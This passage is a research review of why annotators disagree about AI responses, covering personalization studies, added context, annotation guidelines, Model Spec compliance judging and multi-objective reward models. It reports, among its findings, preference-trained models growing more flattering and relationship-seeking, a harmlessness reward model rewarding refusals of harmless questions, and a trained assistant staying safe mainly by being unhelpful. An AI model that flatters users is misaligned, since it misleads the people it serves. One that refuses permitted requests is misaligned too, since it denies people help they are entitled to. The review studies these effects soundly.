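In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice the difference in conversation. They invited 530 of the PRISM participants back after two years to talk to four models without knowing which was which. One model was trained on everyone's PRISM preferences, and another was also trained on the participant's own ratings. The third had a description of the participant in its instructions, and the fourth was an ordinary Llama model.

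People preferred both models trained on PRISM to the other two. Training on the participant's own ratings helped only marginally more. Training on PRISM preferences also made the models wordier, more flattering and more inclined to build a relationship with the user, all of which people tended to reward. Shared tastes seem to have mattered more than individual ones, although a person's preferences can change in two years.

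### The share of disagreement that personal information explains

On the PRISM benchmark, the generic reward model that Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested got 36.7 percent of pairs wrong. P-GenRM removed about 6 percent of those errors, a gain of 2.1 points before rounding, and about 13 percent in its best result.

If a model gains accuracy by recognizing people with fixed minority preferences, each percentage point of accuracy accounts for at most two percentage points of disagreement. For example, suppose 10 percent of people always prefer the less popular response in a pair. A generic model is wrong about those 10 percent, while two people chosen at random disagree 18 percent of the time (2 × 0.10 × 0.90).

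If people disagree on 30 percent of pairs, the estimates are as follows.

| Information about the person | Gain in accuracy | Disagreement it could explain | Share of all disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics, for most judges | About 1 point or less | Up to 2 points | Less than a tenth |
| Past choices, P-GenRM | 2.1 points | Up to 4 points | Up to a seventh |
| Past choices, P-GenRM with repeated scoring | 4.8 points | Up to 10 points | Up to a third |

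The 30 percent is assumed because PRISM has no agreement rate of its own. The calculation also leaves out people who prefer the same response but differ in how reliably they choose it. On Chatbot Arena, the results imply that differences between people account for anywhere from almost none to more than half of the disagreement. The PRISM range is at least compatible with the two-week repeat study in the previous section, in which stable differences between people accounted for about a quarter of disagreement on other labelling tasks.

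These estimates describe what current models can detect, and the true share of stable differences could be larger. Five to fifteen choices may be far too few to reveal a person's tastes. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied four people who had labelled how pairs of sentences relate to each other and explained their answers. A classifier picked the right person 57 percent of the time from a single label and explanation, compared with 25 percent for guessing, and 96 percent of the time when it averaged 50 of them. This shows that stable differences can be hard to see in a few judgments. But the classifier could also use people's writing habits, so the result doesn't show that their preferences were equally distinctive.

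However, more data may not help current methods. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found no significant link between how many labels a person had supplied and how accurately models predicted that person's judgments of text. The models did worse for people who tended to disagree with others, whose choices a generic model is also most likely to get wrong.

Researchers cannot easily avoid the problem by asking other people to judge what would suit a particular user. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), even trained annotators agreed only moderately about the quality of personalized answers. The paper recommends that, ideally, users judge the answers themselves.

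Even a large gain in accuracy would not prove that people differ in taste. Like high self-agreement, it could also occur because each person weights the criteria in a fixed way or habitually reads vague prompts in one way.

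## Experiments that change the instructions or the context

If people disagree because the question leaves out information, supplying it should increase agreement. In preference data, the user's prompt often omits who is asking and why, and the annotator's instructions often don't define "better". In the most direct experiment with human judges, describing the user's situation removed only about a tenth of the disagreement. Detailed instructions can remove most of it, but perhaps by replacing the annotators' preferences with those of whoever wrote the instructions.

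### Describing the user's situation

*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) studied requests such as "Is coffee good for you?", where the best answer may depend on whether the user has high blood pressure. GPT-4o classified 3,580 queries from five sets of test prompts. It labeled 76 percent as open-ended, meaning that many detailed answers would do, 18 percent as missing essential information, and 2 percent as ambiguous. Underspecification therefore looks very common or fairly rare depending on the definition. The narrower figures are close to the share of sharp disputes, about a fifth, that the taxonomy in the previous section linked to underspecified tasks.

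The researchers then had AI models write an average of about nine follow-up questions, with answers, for each query. For a query about a five-day trip to Switzerland, the questions covered the budget, the preferred activities and who else was travelling. People compared responses from three pairs of closely ranked models under three conditions: with no context, with context shown only to the judges, and with context shown to both the judges and the models writing the responses. In each condition, three people judged the responses to each of 100 queries per pair of models, and they could declare a tie.

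The published agreement figures give the share of judgments that match the most common answer. This measure is generous, because a two-to-one split counts as 67 percent and even three different answers count as 33 percent. The published win rates show how many queries had a majority verdict, which is enough to work out how often a randomly chosen pair of judges gave the same answer. For GPT-4o and Gemini without context, all three judges agreed on 30 queries, split two to one on 52 and gave three different answers on 18. A pair of judges agreed (30 + 52/3) / 100, or 47 percent of the time. The table gives this rate for each condition, with the published figure in brackets.

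| Models compared | No context | Context for judges only | Context for judges and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 47% (71%) | 52% (75%) | 55% (76%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 39% (66%) | 48% (71%) | 53% (75%) |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 48% (71%) | 51% (74%) | 53% (74%) |

All these rates are well below the usual 65 to 75 percent, probably because judges could declare ties and the models were close in quality.

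Showing the context only to the judges is the cleanest test, because the responses stay the same. Disagreement fell from about 55 to 50 percent on average. It fell for all three pairs of models, but none of these decreases was statistically significant on its own. Judges who saw the context also had to check both responses against every follow-up answer before choosing, so closer reading may explain part of the fall. But the models had not seen the context, so both responses may have fitted it equally badly. In that case, the experiment would understate how much missing context matters.

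Context changed the winner less often than the headline result suggests. The human judges' majority verdicts favored Gemini over GPT-4o by 49 to 40 percent without context, and by 51 to 41 percent when the judges saw the same responses with context. GPT-4o took the lead, by 53 to 33 percent, only after both models wrote new responses using the context, because it made better use of the extra information. AI judges did reverse their overall verdict on the original responses when shown the context, raising GPT-4o's share of wins from 39 to 54 percent.

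For Claude and Llama, showing human judges the context raised the share of ties from 4 to 18 percent. Judges who know what a user wants may find that two answers serve that user equally well, so more context does not always produce a clearer winner.

### Pairs where the context decides the answer

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, built a dataset in which the context determines which response is better. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo wrote two responses and two contexts, each favoring a different response. One prompt is a request for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A response about vitamins and history suits a student in a nutrition class, while one about sales suits a student entering a business competition.

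AI models scored about 50 percent without the context, as the design guarantees. In small checks, people who saw the context picked the intended response 97 percent of the time when the context stated a criterion and 95 percent when it described a scenario. The researchers deliberately made these choices easy. Their dataset shows that missing context can produce an even split, but not how often this happens in ordinary preference data.

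Their test on 1,000 real votes from Chatbot Arena is more informative. GPT-4 guessed a context for each vote from the prompt and the two responses. The four best models had an accuracy of 77 to 78 percent without this context, and adding it raised their accuracy by only one to two points. When GPT-4 was also shown which response the user had chosen, the contexts it wrote raised the same models' accuracy to 86 to 91 percent. This larger gain is hard to interpret, because a context written with knowledge of the user's choice can reveal that choice. For many pairs, one could invent a plausible context to justify either response, even if the user chose carelessly. The contexts guessed without the vote may also miss what the user had in mind, so the small gain does not rule out a larger effect from the true context.

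Pitis and colleagues also separate two ways in which a reward model can get a margin wrong. Let *c* be the user's true context and *g* the context that the reward model assumes. Write *d*(*c*) for the true reward margin, and *m*(*c*) and *m*(*g*) for the margins that the reward model gives in each context. Then

|*d*(*c*) − *m*(*g*)| ≤ |*d*(*c*) − *m*(*c*)| + |*m*(*c*) − *m*(*g*)|

Suppose the panicking user wants comfort, and the true margin in favor of the warm reply is 1.5. A reward model that was told the user wants comfort would give a margin of 1.2, an error of 0.3. If it scores the replies as if the user wanted a plan, and gives a margin of −1.0, the error is 2.5, of which 2.2 comes from the wrong assumption. Here the developer would gain far more from learning what the user wants than from improving the reward model's judgments within a known context.

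### Near-total agreement on narrow questions

*PairPref*, which tests whether assistants apply a remembered preference at the right times, shows how high agreement can be when a question is narrow and the situation is fully described. In one example, a user at a market stall asks which drink to buy, and the assistant has a record that the user accepts only hand-poured, single-origin coffee. In one version the user can afford anything, and in the other the user has only enough credit for the self-serve urn. Two annotators read 400 such situations and agreed 99.25 percent of the time on whether the preference should guide the answer.

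The same annotators agreed less when the question was broader. When they marked which of four replies were acceptable, they agreed on 87.7 percent of individual replies but chose exactly the same set in 62 percent of situations. Four independent judgments with 87.7 percent agreement on each would produce about the same result (0.877⁴ ≈ 0.59).

Deciding whether a coffee preference applies is easier than comparing two complete answers. The annotators only had to notice one decisive fact, such as the lack of credit, rather than weigh tone, length, accuracy and detail against each other. The researchers had also designed each situation to favor one answer, and they revised at least one situation in 107 of the 200 pairs before the annotators saw them.

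*BenchPreS* (2026), which also tests when assistants should apply preferences, goes further by removing every item on which its three annotators disagreed. The removed items include distinctive formatting in formal messages, which some annotators found more readable and others found inappropriate. Similar disputes over format are common in ordinary preference data.

### Spelling out the standard of judgment

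The best experiment on annotation instructions concerns hate speech, not AI answers. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish *descriptive* annotation, which asks people for their own views, from *prescriptive* annotation, which asks them to apply one standard set out in the guidelines. They randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20, and everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

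| Instruction | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

People asked to apply only a short definition agreed about as little as people asked for their own opinions, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disputed. Röttger and colleagues infer that people who receive little guidance rely on their own views. Many preference datasets probably have the same problem, because an instruction to choose the more "helpful" response also gives little guidance.

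The raw percentages understate the effect of the detailed guidelines. Annotators used one label much more often than the other, so they would have agreed around 70 percent of the time by chance. If both labels had been equally common, the same kappas would correspond to raw agreement of about 60 percent for personal opinions, 58 percent with the short definition and 89 percent with the detailed guidelines.

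Detailed rules also produce high agreement when people judge AI answers by a single criterion. In *CompOrca* (2026), two annotators used a fixed codebook to decide whether a response complied with a request. They agreed on 96.7 percent of 150 examples, with a kappa of 0.93. The codebook settled ambiguous cases. For instance, choosing "not enough information" counted as compliance if a multiple-choice question offered that option, but saying that the question had no answer counted as noncompliance if it offered no such option.

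### Scores, choices and ties

How people record their judgments can also change how much they agree. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, annotators who compared pairs of images agreed more on the ranking than those who scored each image from 1 to 5. The correlation between an individual's ranking and the group's ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 for pairs and from 0.71 to 0.87 for scores.

People used the scoring scale very differently. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of images they scored 1 or 5 ranged from 10 to 81 percent. Someone who gives mostly extreme scores leaves many images tied, so two people with similar tastes can produce different rankings. Asking people to choose between two images avoids this problem but doesn't show how good they think either one is.

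As in MT-Bench, people often disagree about whether to call a tie. For *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared 120 pairs of answers, and the researchers dropped one person who agreed less with the others. Among the remaining five, 63 percent of disagreements were between someone who called a tie and someone who picked a winner. When two people both picked a winner, their average kappa was 0.68, which corresponds to about 84 percent raw agreement if the first and second answers are each picked half the time.

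Experiments that compare annotation formats need comparable annotators. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports that agreement was higher with a five-point scale than with a two-way choice, and higher still with the new format it proposes. But a different group of five people used each format, so differences between the groups could partly explain the results. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) concludes more broadly that human feedback reflects the interface as well as people's underlying preferences.

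### When agreement comes from the designer's values

Strict instructions can raise agreement without changing what annotators prefer, so a rise in agreement does not show that the original disagreement came from vague wording. Suppose a guide tells Ana and Ben to prefer the shorter reply unless the user explicitly asks for emotional support. Both will pick the blunt reply to the panicking user, even though Ben still prefers the warm one. A reward model trained on these labels will learn the guide's priorities, and the labels will not record that Ben disagrees with them.

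Röttger and colleagues would not regard this as a failure, because prescriptive annotation is supposed to apply a single standard. A company that moderates posts, for example, needs labels that follow its policy. The researchers assigned people at random, so personal views probably varied as much in the group with detailed guidelines as in the group that gave its own opinions. Agreement may have risen because the guidelines led people to set those views aside, or because the guidelines clarified what "hateful" means and changed people's own answers as well. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because nobody in the guidelines group answered the personal question.

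Adding context can raise the same difficulty. Telling annotators that a user has high blood pressure gives them information, but telling them that the user wants a short answer also tells them what to value. This is appropriate when the preference comes from the user, whose wishes the annotators are trying to serve. If a researcher invents the preference, annotators may agree more often without showing what the actual user wanted.

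Researchers could tell the explanations apart by having the same people judge the same pairs several times, sometimes giving their own preference and sometimes the verdict a guide requires, because each explanation predicts a different pattern of answers.

| Judgment | Underspecification | Pluralism |
|---|---|---|
| Own preference, with the original prompt | Low agreement | Low agreement |
| Own preference, with facts about the user added | Agreement rises | Agreement stays low |
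| Verdict required by a detailed guide | High agreement | High agreement |
| Own preference again, after reading the guide | Agreement stays high if the guide clarified the question | Agreement falls back |

Both explanations predict high agreement when people follow the guide, so measuring that agreement alone cannot distinguish them. To distinguish them, an experiment would need to compare people's own preferences before and after they receive the missing information.

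Researchers should repeat some judgments without changing anything, to measure noise. They should also vary whether annotators judge with or without the guide first, because people may keep following a guide after they have been told to stop. As a further check, researchers could give other annotators a guide with the opposite priorities. If each guide produced 90 percent agreement, but on opposite winners, the agreement would clearly depend on the guide and not on a shared preference.

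Annotators could also record which rule decided each label and whether they personally agree with the result. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) observes that ordinary prescriptive annotation doesn't preserve which guideline led to each label, and proposes recording the guideline with the label. Developers could then tell whether people misunderstood a rule or understood it but disliked it.

### Judging compliance with written specifications

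AI developers now write down much of what they want from their assistants. OpenAI publishes a framework for how its models should behave, called the Model Spec, and explains it in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). OpenAI wants its models to follow the document's order of authority, along with applicable instructions from developers and users, even when some people would disagree with the result. In Röttger and colleagues' terms, this is a prescriptive standard.

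Written principles still leave room for judgment, which Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) call "alignment discretion" in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*. In their example, a user feels tired and has trouble concentrating. An assistant could prioritize being accurate about the possible causes, referring the user to a doctor or reducing the user's anxiety. All three are reasonable, but annotators who rank them differently will prefer different responses.

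Buyl and colleagues also note that, under an earlier version of Anthropic's constitution, the AI model that compared responses drew one principle at a time from the list. The written principles could therefore add variation to the labels, because the model might judge the same pair of responses differently under "be accurate" than under "reduce anxiety."

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, measured how consistently AI judges apply the Model Spec. They gave Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the entire document and asked each to judge 5,000 responses from OpenAI models. Agreement between pairs of judges ranged from 67.5 to 76.8 percent. This is almost the same range as human agreement on preferences, even though the judges had a long written standard.

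In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied one. o3 judged the response compliant because it contained no falsehoods, while Claude judged that omitting established theories violated the requirement to be factual. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues attribute most disagreements to such differences in interpretation. Some also arose because Claude was stricter, flagging 48 percent of responses as problematic, compared with about 36 percent for the other two models. The scenarios forced a trade-off between two values, so agreement on routine requests is probably higher.

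There is less evidence from human judges. In *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), three paid raters each judged whether 60 responses complied with particular statements in the Model Spec. The kappas for the three pairs of raters were 0.23, 0.01 and −0.02. These values are low, but most of the responses were compliant, and kappa can then be close to zero even when raters usually agree. The study also tested models against Anthropic's 2023 constitution, which is no longer current, but the human raters judged compliance only with the Model Spec.

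*UDHRBench* (2026), which measures whether AI answers align with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, avoids this imbalance by making at least a third of its check cases misaligned. Two people labelled 270 answers as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned, and agreed on 81.9 percent of them. They had written the questions, so they probably shared a clearer understanding of the standard than newly hired annotators would.

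In the table below, a dash means that no raw agreement figure is available.

| Source | Question | Judges | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CompOrca* | Did the response comply with the request? | Two people | 96.7% | 0.93 |
| *UDHRBench* | Does the answer align with the human rights declaration? | Two people who wrote the questions | 81.9% | 0.80, weighted |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Does the response comply with one Model Spec statement? | Three people | — | −0.02 to 0.23 |
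| Zhang, Sleight and colleagues | Does the response comply with the whole Model Spec? | Three AI models | 67.5–76.8% | 0.42 |

The studies differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the question from this table. Still, people agreed most when a codebook had specified in advance how to judge borderline cases, and the AI judges agreed much less when they had to weigh an entire specification.

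People can also agree on a requirement that AI judges apply differently. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of annotators judged whether responses violated written design requirements. The annotators agreed 90 percent of the time on whether praise was excessive, but all three AI judges matched them much less often. The 90 percent figure comes from only 20 comparisons between annotators, so the exact rate is uncertain.

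Judges can agree completely on how to apply a rule and still defeat its purpose. Under one Model Spec statement that Ahmed and colleagues tested, the assistant should try to prevent imminent harm, but also admit its lack of expertise and give only generic advice. In one test, a user's friend lay unconscious beside a pool, nobody else there knew CPR, and the user asked for instructions while waiting for an ambulance. Three assistants gave instructions, and all the AI judges marked all three responses as noncompliant because the instructions were too detailed and the disclaimers too weak.

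Developers therefore have to examine the rule as well as the labels. When a human compliance label conflicts with the verdict an AI grader reaches using a scoring guide, OpenAI checks whether the error lies in the guide, the grader's reading of it or the human label. This can correct vague wording and careless labels, but it does not test whether the people the assistant serves would choose the same rule.

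## Studies that split a preference into separate criteria

Preference labels don't record annotators' reasons, but researchers can recover some of them by scoring each criterion separately and estimating how much each one counts. These scores help explain people's choices but are much less useful for predicting them. They also suggest that real trade-offs between criteria are less common than reward models' scores make them appear.

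### The weighted-sum model

Most of these studies give a response a score *r*ₖ on each criterion *k*, multiply it by a weight *w*ₖ and add up the results:

r = Σ wₖ rₖ

The difference between two responses' totals is the reward margin in the Bradley-Terry model.

Suppose a user asks about taking two common painkillers together. Response A explains how each drug works and gives doses and timings. Response B is shorter, but it asks about kidney disease before recommending anything. On a scale from −2 to +2, every annotator gives A a score of +2 for completeness and 0 for safety, and gives B 0 for completeness and +1 for safety. An annotator who puts weight *w* on completeness and 1 − *w* on safety has a margin in favor of A of

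d = 2w − (1 − w) = 3w − 1

| Weight on completeness | Margin in favor of A | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.4 | 40% |
| 0.33 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 0.8 | 1.4 | 80% |

An annotator becomes more likely to choose A than B when the weight on completeness passes one third. Two annotators who give completeness weights of 0.2 and 0.8 would agree on this pair only 44 percent of the time, even if they score each response identically on every criterion.

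Different weights can change which response wins only when the criteria favor different responses. If response A is better on one criterion and no worse on any other, it wins under any positive weights. Even when annotators split evenly on a pair, two of them chosen at random disagree only half the time. So if annotators gave the same scores on each criterion, chose consistently and differed only in their weights, the criteria would have to conflict on at least 60 percent of pairs to produce 30 percent disagreement.

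In the model, enough completeness can also make up for any loss of safety. A developer who rejects that assumption has to treat safety as a constraint instead of giving it a weight.

### Clinicians who rated the answers and chose between them

The largest study to compare choices with separate ratings is *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed 26,804 comparisons by at least 736 clinicians from more than 28 countries. The clinicians compared answers from 13 language models without knowing which model wrote each answer. They also rated the answers on several criteria from −2 to +2, where a negative score meant a clinically meaningful problem.

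In 5,168 comparisons, both answers had the ratings and other measurements needed for detailed analysis. The table shows how clinicians rated the answer they chose relative to the one they rejected.

| Criterion | Chosen answer rated higher | Both rated the same | Chosen answer rated lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |
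| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |

Elhassan and colleagues emphasize that clinicians rated the chosen answer no higher on harmlessness than the rejected one in 46.0 percent of votes, and they call preference a poor proxy for safety. In most of those votes, however, the two ratings were equal. When the ratings differed, clinicians chose the answer they had rated safer 93 percent of the time (54.0 percent of all votes, out of the 58.0 percent where the ratings differed), so they rarely gave up safety for another quality.

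The equal ratings still matter for developers because when a clinician sees no difference in safety, the clinician chooses on other grounds and the label carries no information about safety. In 19.8 percent of votes, the chosen answer had no advantage on any safety-related criterion. Some of these ties may hide small differences, since a five-point scale is coarse.

The researchers then tested how well different groups of features predicted the choice. They report a pseudo-R², which is 0 if the features predict no better than a coin toss and 1 if they predict every choice with certainty. The last column below converts this into the geometric average of the probabilities that the model gave to the clinician's actual choice.

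| Features | Pseudo-R² | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to answer, or urging the user to seek care | 0.0002 | 50% |
| Harmlessness and accuracy ratings | 0.551 | 73% |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 | 75% |
| All features | 0.731 | 83% |

The paper calls length, clarity and completeness "surface" features and concludes that they explain slightly more of the choices than safety does. But the two groups overlap heavily. Adding the safety ratings to the surface features raises the pseudo-R² by 0.143, and doing the reverse raises it by 0.180. The remaining 0.408, more than half of the total, could be attributed to either group. Completeness is also an odd surface feature in medicine, because an answer that leaves out a warning sign is both incomplete and dangerous.

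Conflict may also be more common than these results suggest. The same clinician rated both answers and chose between them, and the paper does not establish which came first. A clinician who chose first might rate the chosen answer more generously to fit the choice. One who rated first might still let a good overall impression of an answer raise all its scores. If one clinician rated the answers and another chose between them, the ratings would probably predict the choice less well, and more conflicts might appear.

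Comparisons between whole models are weaker evidence. GPT-OSS 120B, the clinicians' favorite model, received a negative harmlessness rating 18.0 percent of the time, compared with 7.2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which came second. The models answered different mixes of cases, so part of the gap may be because GPT-OSS 120B got harder ones.

Clinicians also disagreed within each criterion. Agreement was only moderate on harmlessness and lower on accuracy, where one might most expect a right answer. Conflict between objectives therefore doesn't explain all the disagreement. If it did, clinicians would agree on each criterion and differ only in how they weighted the criteria.

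### Criteria extracted from the data

A rating form can only measure the criteria its designers thought of. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, extracted the criteria from preference data instead.

They converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one embedding from the other in each pair. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to reconstruct these differences from 32 features while using only about four for each pair. This restriction pushes each feature towards one recognizable contrast, such as whether a response uses emojis.

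A language model wrote a short description of each feature based on five pairs in which the feature was especially strong. Another model applied each description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discarded features whose descriptions did not match. They then estimated how strongly each remaining feature predicted people's choices, after adjusting for length.

The researchers applied this method to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. They scored predictions by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The features, a handful of describable contrasts per pair, averaged 0.672, and a reward model trained on the full text averaged 0.766. The features therefore achieved about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over chance.

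The features also resembled the reasons people gave. Annotators had written explanations for some of their choices, and the researchers checked 5,000 of them. At least one of the features active in the pair matched the explanation in 60.4 percent of cases, compared with 33.3 percent for the same number of random inactive features. Written explanations can be unreliable, but a match rate this far above chance suggests the features capture more than statistical quirks.

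Some datasets contain opposite preferences. The figures below show how much a feature changed a response's chance of winning, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Feature | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |
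| PRISM | Has a neutral, formal tone | +9 |

Flippant jokes also helped a response on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt it in Anthropic's data. Developers often train a single reward model on several datasets at once, which may average these opposing preferences. The people, prompts and instructions all differ between these datasets, so the comparison does not show whether people's values differ or the same people would want different things in different settings.

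A feature's weight also doesn't necessarily reflect annotators' values. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasized environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, even though three quarters of the annotators placed themselves at the political center or left. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. A reward model could still learn to penalize the topic even when it is relevant.

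Relatively few labels can determine how a reward model weighs safety. After training on the Chatbot Arena votes, a reward model picked the right response on only 8.9 percent of a benchmark's safety questions, where guessing would score 25 percent. When the researchers reversed 1,000 labels in which a refusal had typically lost to an unsafe response, accuracy on these questions rose to 46.2 percent, with no loss of overall performance.

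Community Alignment records who made each judgment, so the researchers could also estimate separate weights for each annotator. The weights varied most for the choice between paragraphs and bulleted lists. Most people preferred lists, but an estimated 18 percent preferred paragraphs. If two responses differed only in this way and everyone chose the format they preferred, two randomly chosen people would disagree about 30 percent of the time.

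Knowing this taste helps much less than that figure suggests, because real responses differ in many ways at once. Using up to 16 of each annotator's conversations to learn their weight on paragraphs raised AUC by at most 1.1 percent. Other researchers also obtained small gains from people's past choices, though personalizing more features might help more.

### Learned weights and the accuracy ceiling

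The model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* shows how much the weights matter. An AI model examined participants' choices and proposed about 50 criteria that might explain them, and a second pass merged the duplicates. In one run, this left twelve features. Three concerned memory:

- whether the notes about the user were relevant to the question
- whether the notes justified what the response assumed about the user
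- whether the response assumed too much

The other nine criteria covered the quality, framing and form of the response. The researchers then used regression to fit one set of weights to data from some participants and tested those weights on others. The test used only the 291 pairs on which people had a strong preference.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always choose the response without memory | 55.0% |
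| AI judge | 58.1% |
| AI judge told which criteria to consider | 59.6% |
| Learned weights, memory features only | 62.5% |
| Learned weights, other features only | 67.0% |
| Learned weights, all features | 72.8% |

Telling the judge which criteria to consider added only 1.5 points. Learning the weight of each criterion from people's choices gave a result another 13 points higher. The 72.8 percent figure, based on 291 pairs, has a margin of error of about 5 points either way, which is too small to explain the difference.

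The AI judge seems to have overvalued personalization. It picked the response that used the person's notes in 67.2 percent of comparisons, while participants did so in 45.0 percent. The learned model gave the most weight to more headings and greater length, followed by the relevance of the notes. Those weights came from other people, so the improvement reflects tastes that participants shared.

None of these methods raises the accuracy ceiling for a fixed set of information, because scores calculated from the text of two responses can't contain more information than the text itself. The memory model came closer to the ceiling than the AI judges did. Movva and colleagues extracted features that were easier to understand, at some loss of accuracy.

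Information about the annotator can raise the limit on how accurately their choices can be predicted. The clinical ratings are an extreme case because they come from the same person who made the choice. They predict that choice well, but a developer doesn't have a user's ratings for an answer the assistant has just written.

How much people agree on each criterion also limits how accurately a reward model can predict their ratings of it. A model could predict harmlessness ratings more accurately than overall preferences if people agree more about harmlessness. However, clinicians' low agreement on accuracy shows that splitting a judgment into criteria does not guarantee higher agreement.

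### Reward models that rank the same responses differently

Many developers now score the criteria with separate reward models, and these conflict much more often than the clinicians' ratings did. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) measured how often two such models rank a pair of responses the same way. Two unrelated models would agree 50 percent of the time.

| Objectives | Same order |
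|---|---|
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | 26% |
| Humor and helpfulness | 36–38% |
| Quality of a summary and faithfulness to the original | 44% |

The harmlessness and helpfulness models disagreed on nearly three quarters of pairs. If people's own judgments of harmlessness and helpfulness conflicted as often, differences in how people weight the two criteria could alone produce 30 percent disagreement, since that requires conflict on only 60 percent of pairs.

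But the harmlessness model is a poor measure of harm. Lee and colleagues found that, on Anthropic's prompts, it rewarded refusals to answer harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. A different harmlessness model penalized the same refusals. In such cases, the apparent trade-off is an error in one of the scores.

The paper also does not specify whether the two responses in a pair answered the same prompt. If they did not, some of the conflict may come from differences between the prompts. A detailed answer to a dangerous question could score higher on helpfulness and lower on harmlessness than a brief answer to a safe one. Annotators do not face that kind of conflict, because they always choose between answers to the same question.

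Even two responses to the same prompt can have opposite scores without posing a real choice. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives examples scored by reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. In the table, a positive difference favors the first response.

| Request | First response | Second response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
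|---|---|---|---|---|
| A senator's home address | Gives a supposed address | Declines | +10.09 | −45.38 |
| Help with a phishing website | Declines, but offers help with a legitimate site | Declines and warns that phishing is a crime | +16.87 | −6.19 |
| A senator's home address | Declines | Declines with the same ending | −0.25 | +2.69 |
| How to manipulate people emotionally | Declines | Declines in slightly different words | +1.98 | −2.62 |

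All four pairs count as conflicts if one looks only at the signs of the scores. When one response gives out an address and the other does not, choosing between them requires weighing the user's request against the senator's safety. But the opposite scores reflect little more than phrasing when both responses decline in similar words.

The simulated labels in this study make some of these differences in phrasing look like firm preferences. The study applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the difference between two responses' scores on a criterion to get the probability that each one wins. Of the two refusals about manipulation, the first would win on helpfulness 88 percent of the time, and the second would win on harmlessness 93 percent of the time. A dataset built this way would usually record a conflict between them, even though most readers would consider them interchangeable.

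Real trade-offs don't always divide people either. On these scores, giving out the address ranks higher only if helpfulness gets more than 82 percent of the weight. For the phishing request, offering help with a legitimate site ranks higher whenever helpfulness gets more than 27 percent. People who give helpfulness between 27 and 82 percent of the weight would therefore agree on both requests, even though some of them care much more about safety than others. The exact thresholds depend on the reward models' arbitrary units, but people with very different weights can still choose the same label.

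Vu and colleagues also report that the criteria conflicted on 50 to 60 percent of the pairs their method selected for labelling from a safety dataset with two criteria, and on 58 to 80 percent of those from a dataset with five. The method favors pairs on which the current assistant disagrees with at least one criterion, which includes every conflict because the assistant can't agree with both sides. These percentages are therefore not estimates of how common conflict is.

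Some developers remove conflicting pairs before training. When Vu and colleagues did this, the assistant's average reward fell in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets. Reward models supplied both the training labels and the final scores, so the experiment shows that keeping conflicting pairs raises the assistant's scores from those models, but not whether people would prefer the resulting assistant.

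### Whether better responses remove the conflict

In the painkiller example, annotators chose between a complete answer and a safer one. Suppose a third response, C, gives the doses and timings and also asks about kidney disease, and so scores +2 for completeness and +1 for safety. C beats both A and B for any positive weights on the two criteria. Annotators would still disagree about A and B, but the developer would not need to settle that dispute, because the assistant could aim for C.

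Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, argue that prompts often prevent an assistant from finding such responses. They first tried drawing more responses to each prompt, in samples of 16, 32 and 64. From each sample, they trained an assistant to prefer the highest-scoring safe response to a low-scoring one, unsafe where possible. Training on safety and helpfulness together produced helpfulness win rates of 54.4, 53.0 and 54.3 percent, so the extra responses made almost no difference. Training on the two objectives in sequence produced win rates between 34 and 46 percent, below the starting model's 50 percent.

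On prompts meant to test safety, the model mostly stayed safe by being unhelpful. More than 30 percent of its responses received the lowest possible score for helpfulness, no matter how many responses the researchers sampled.

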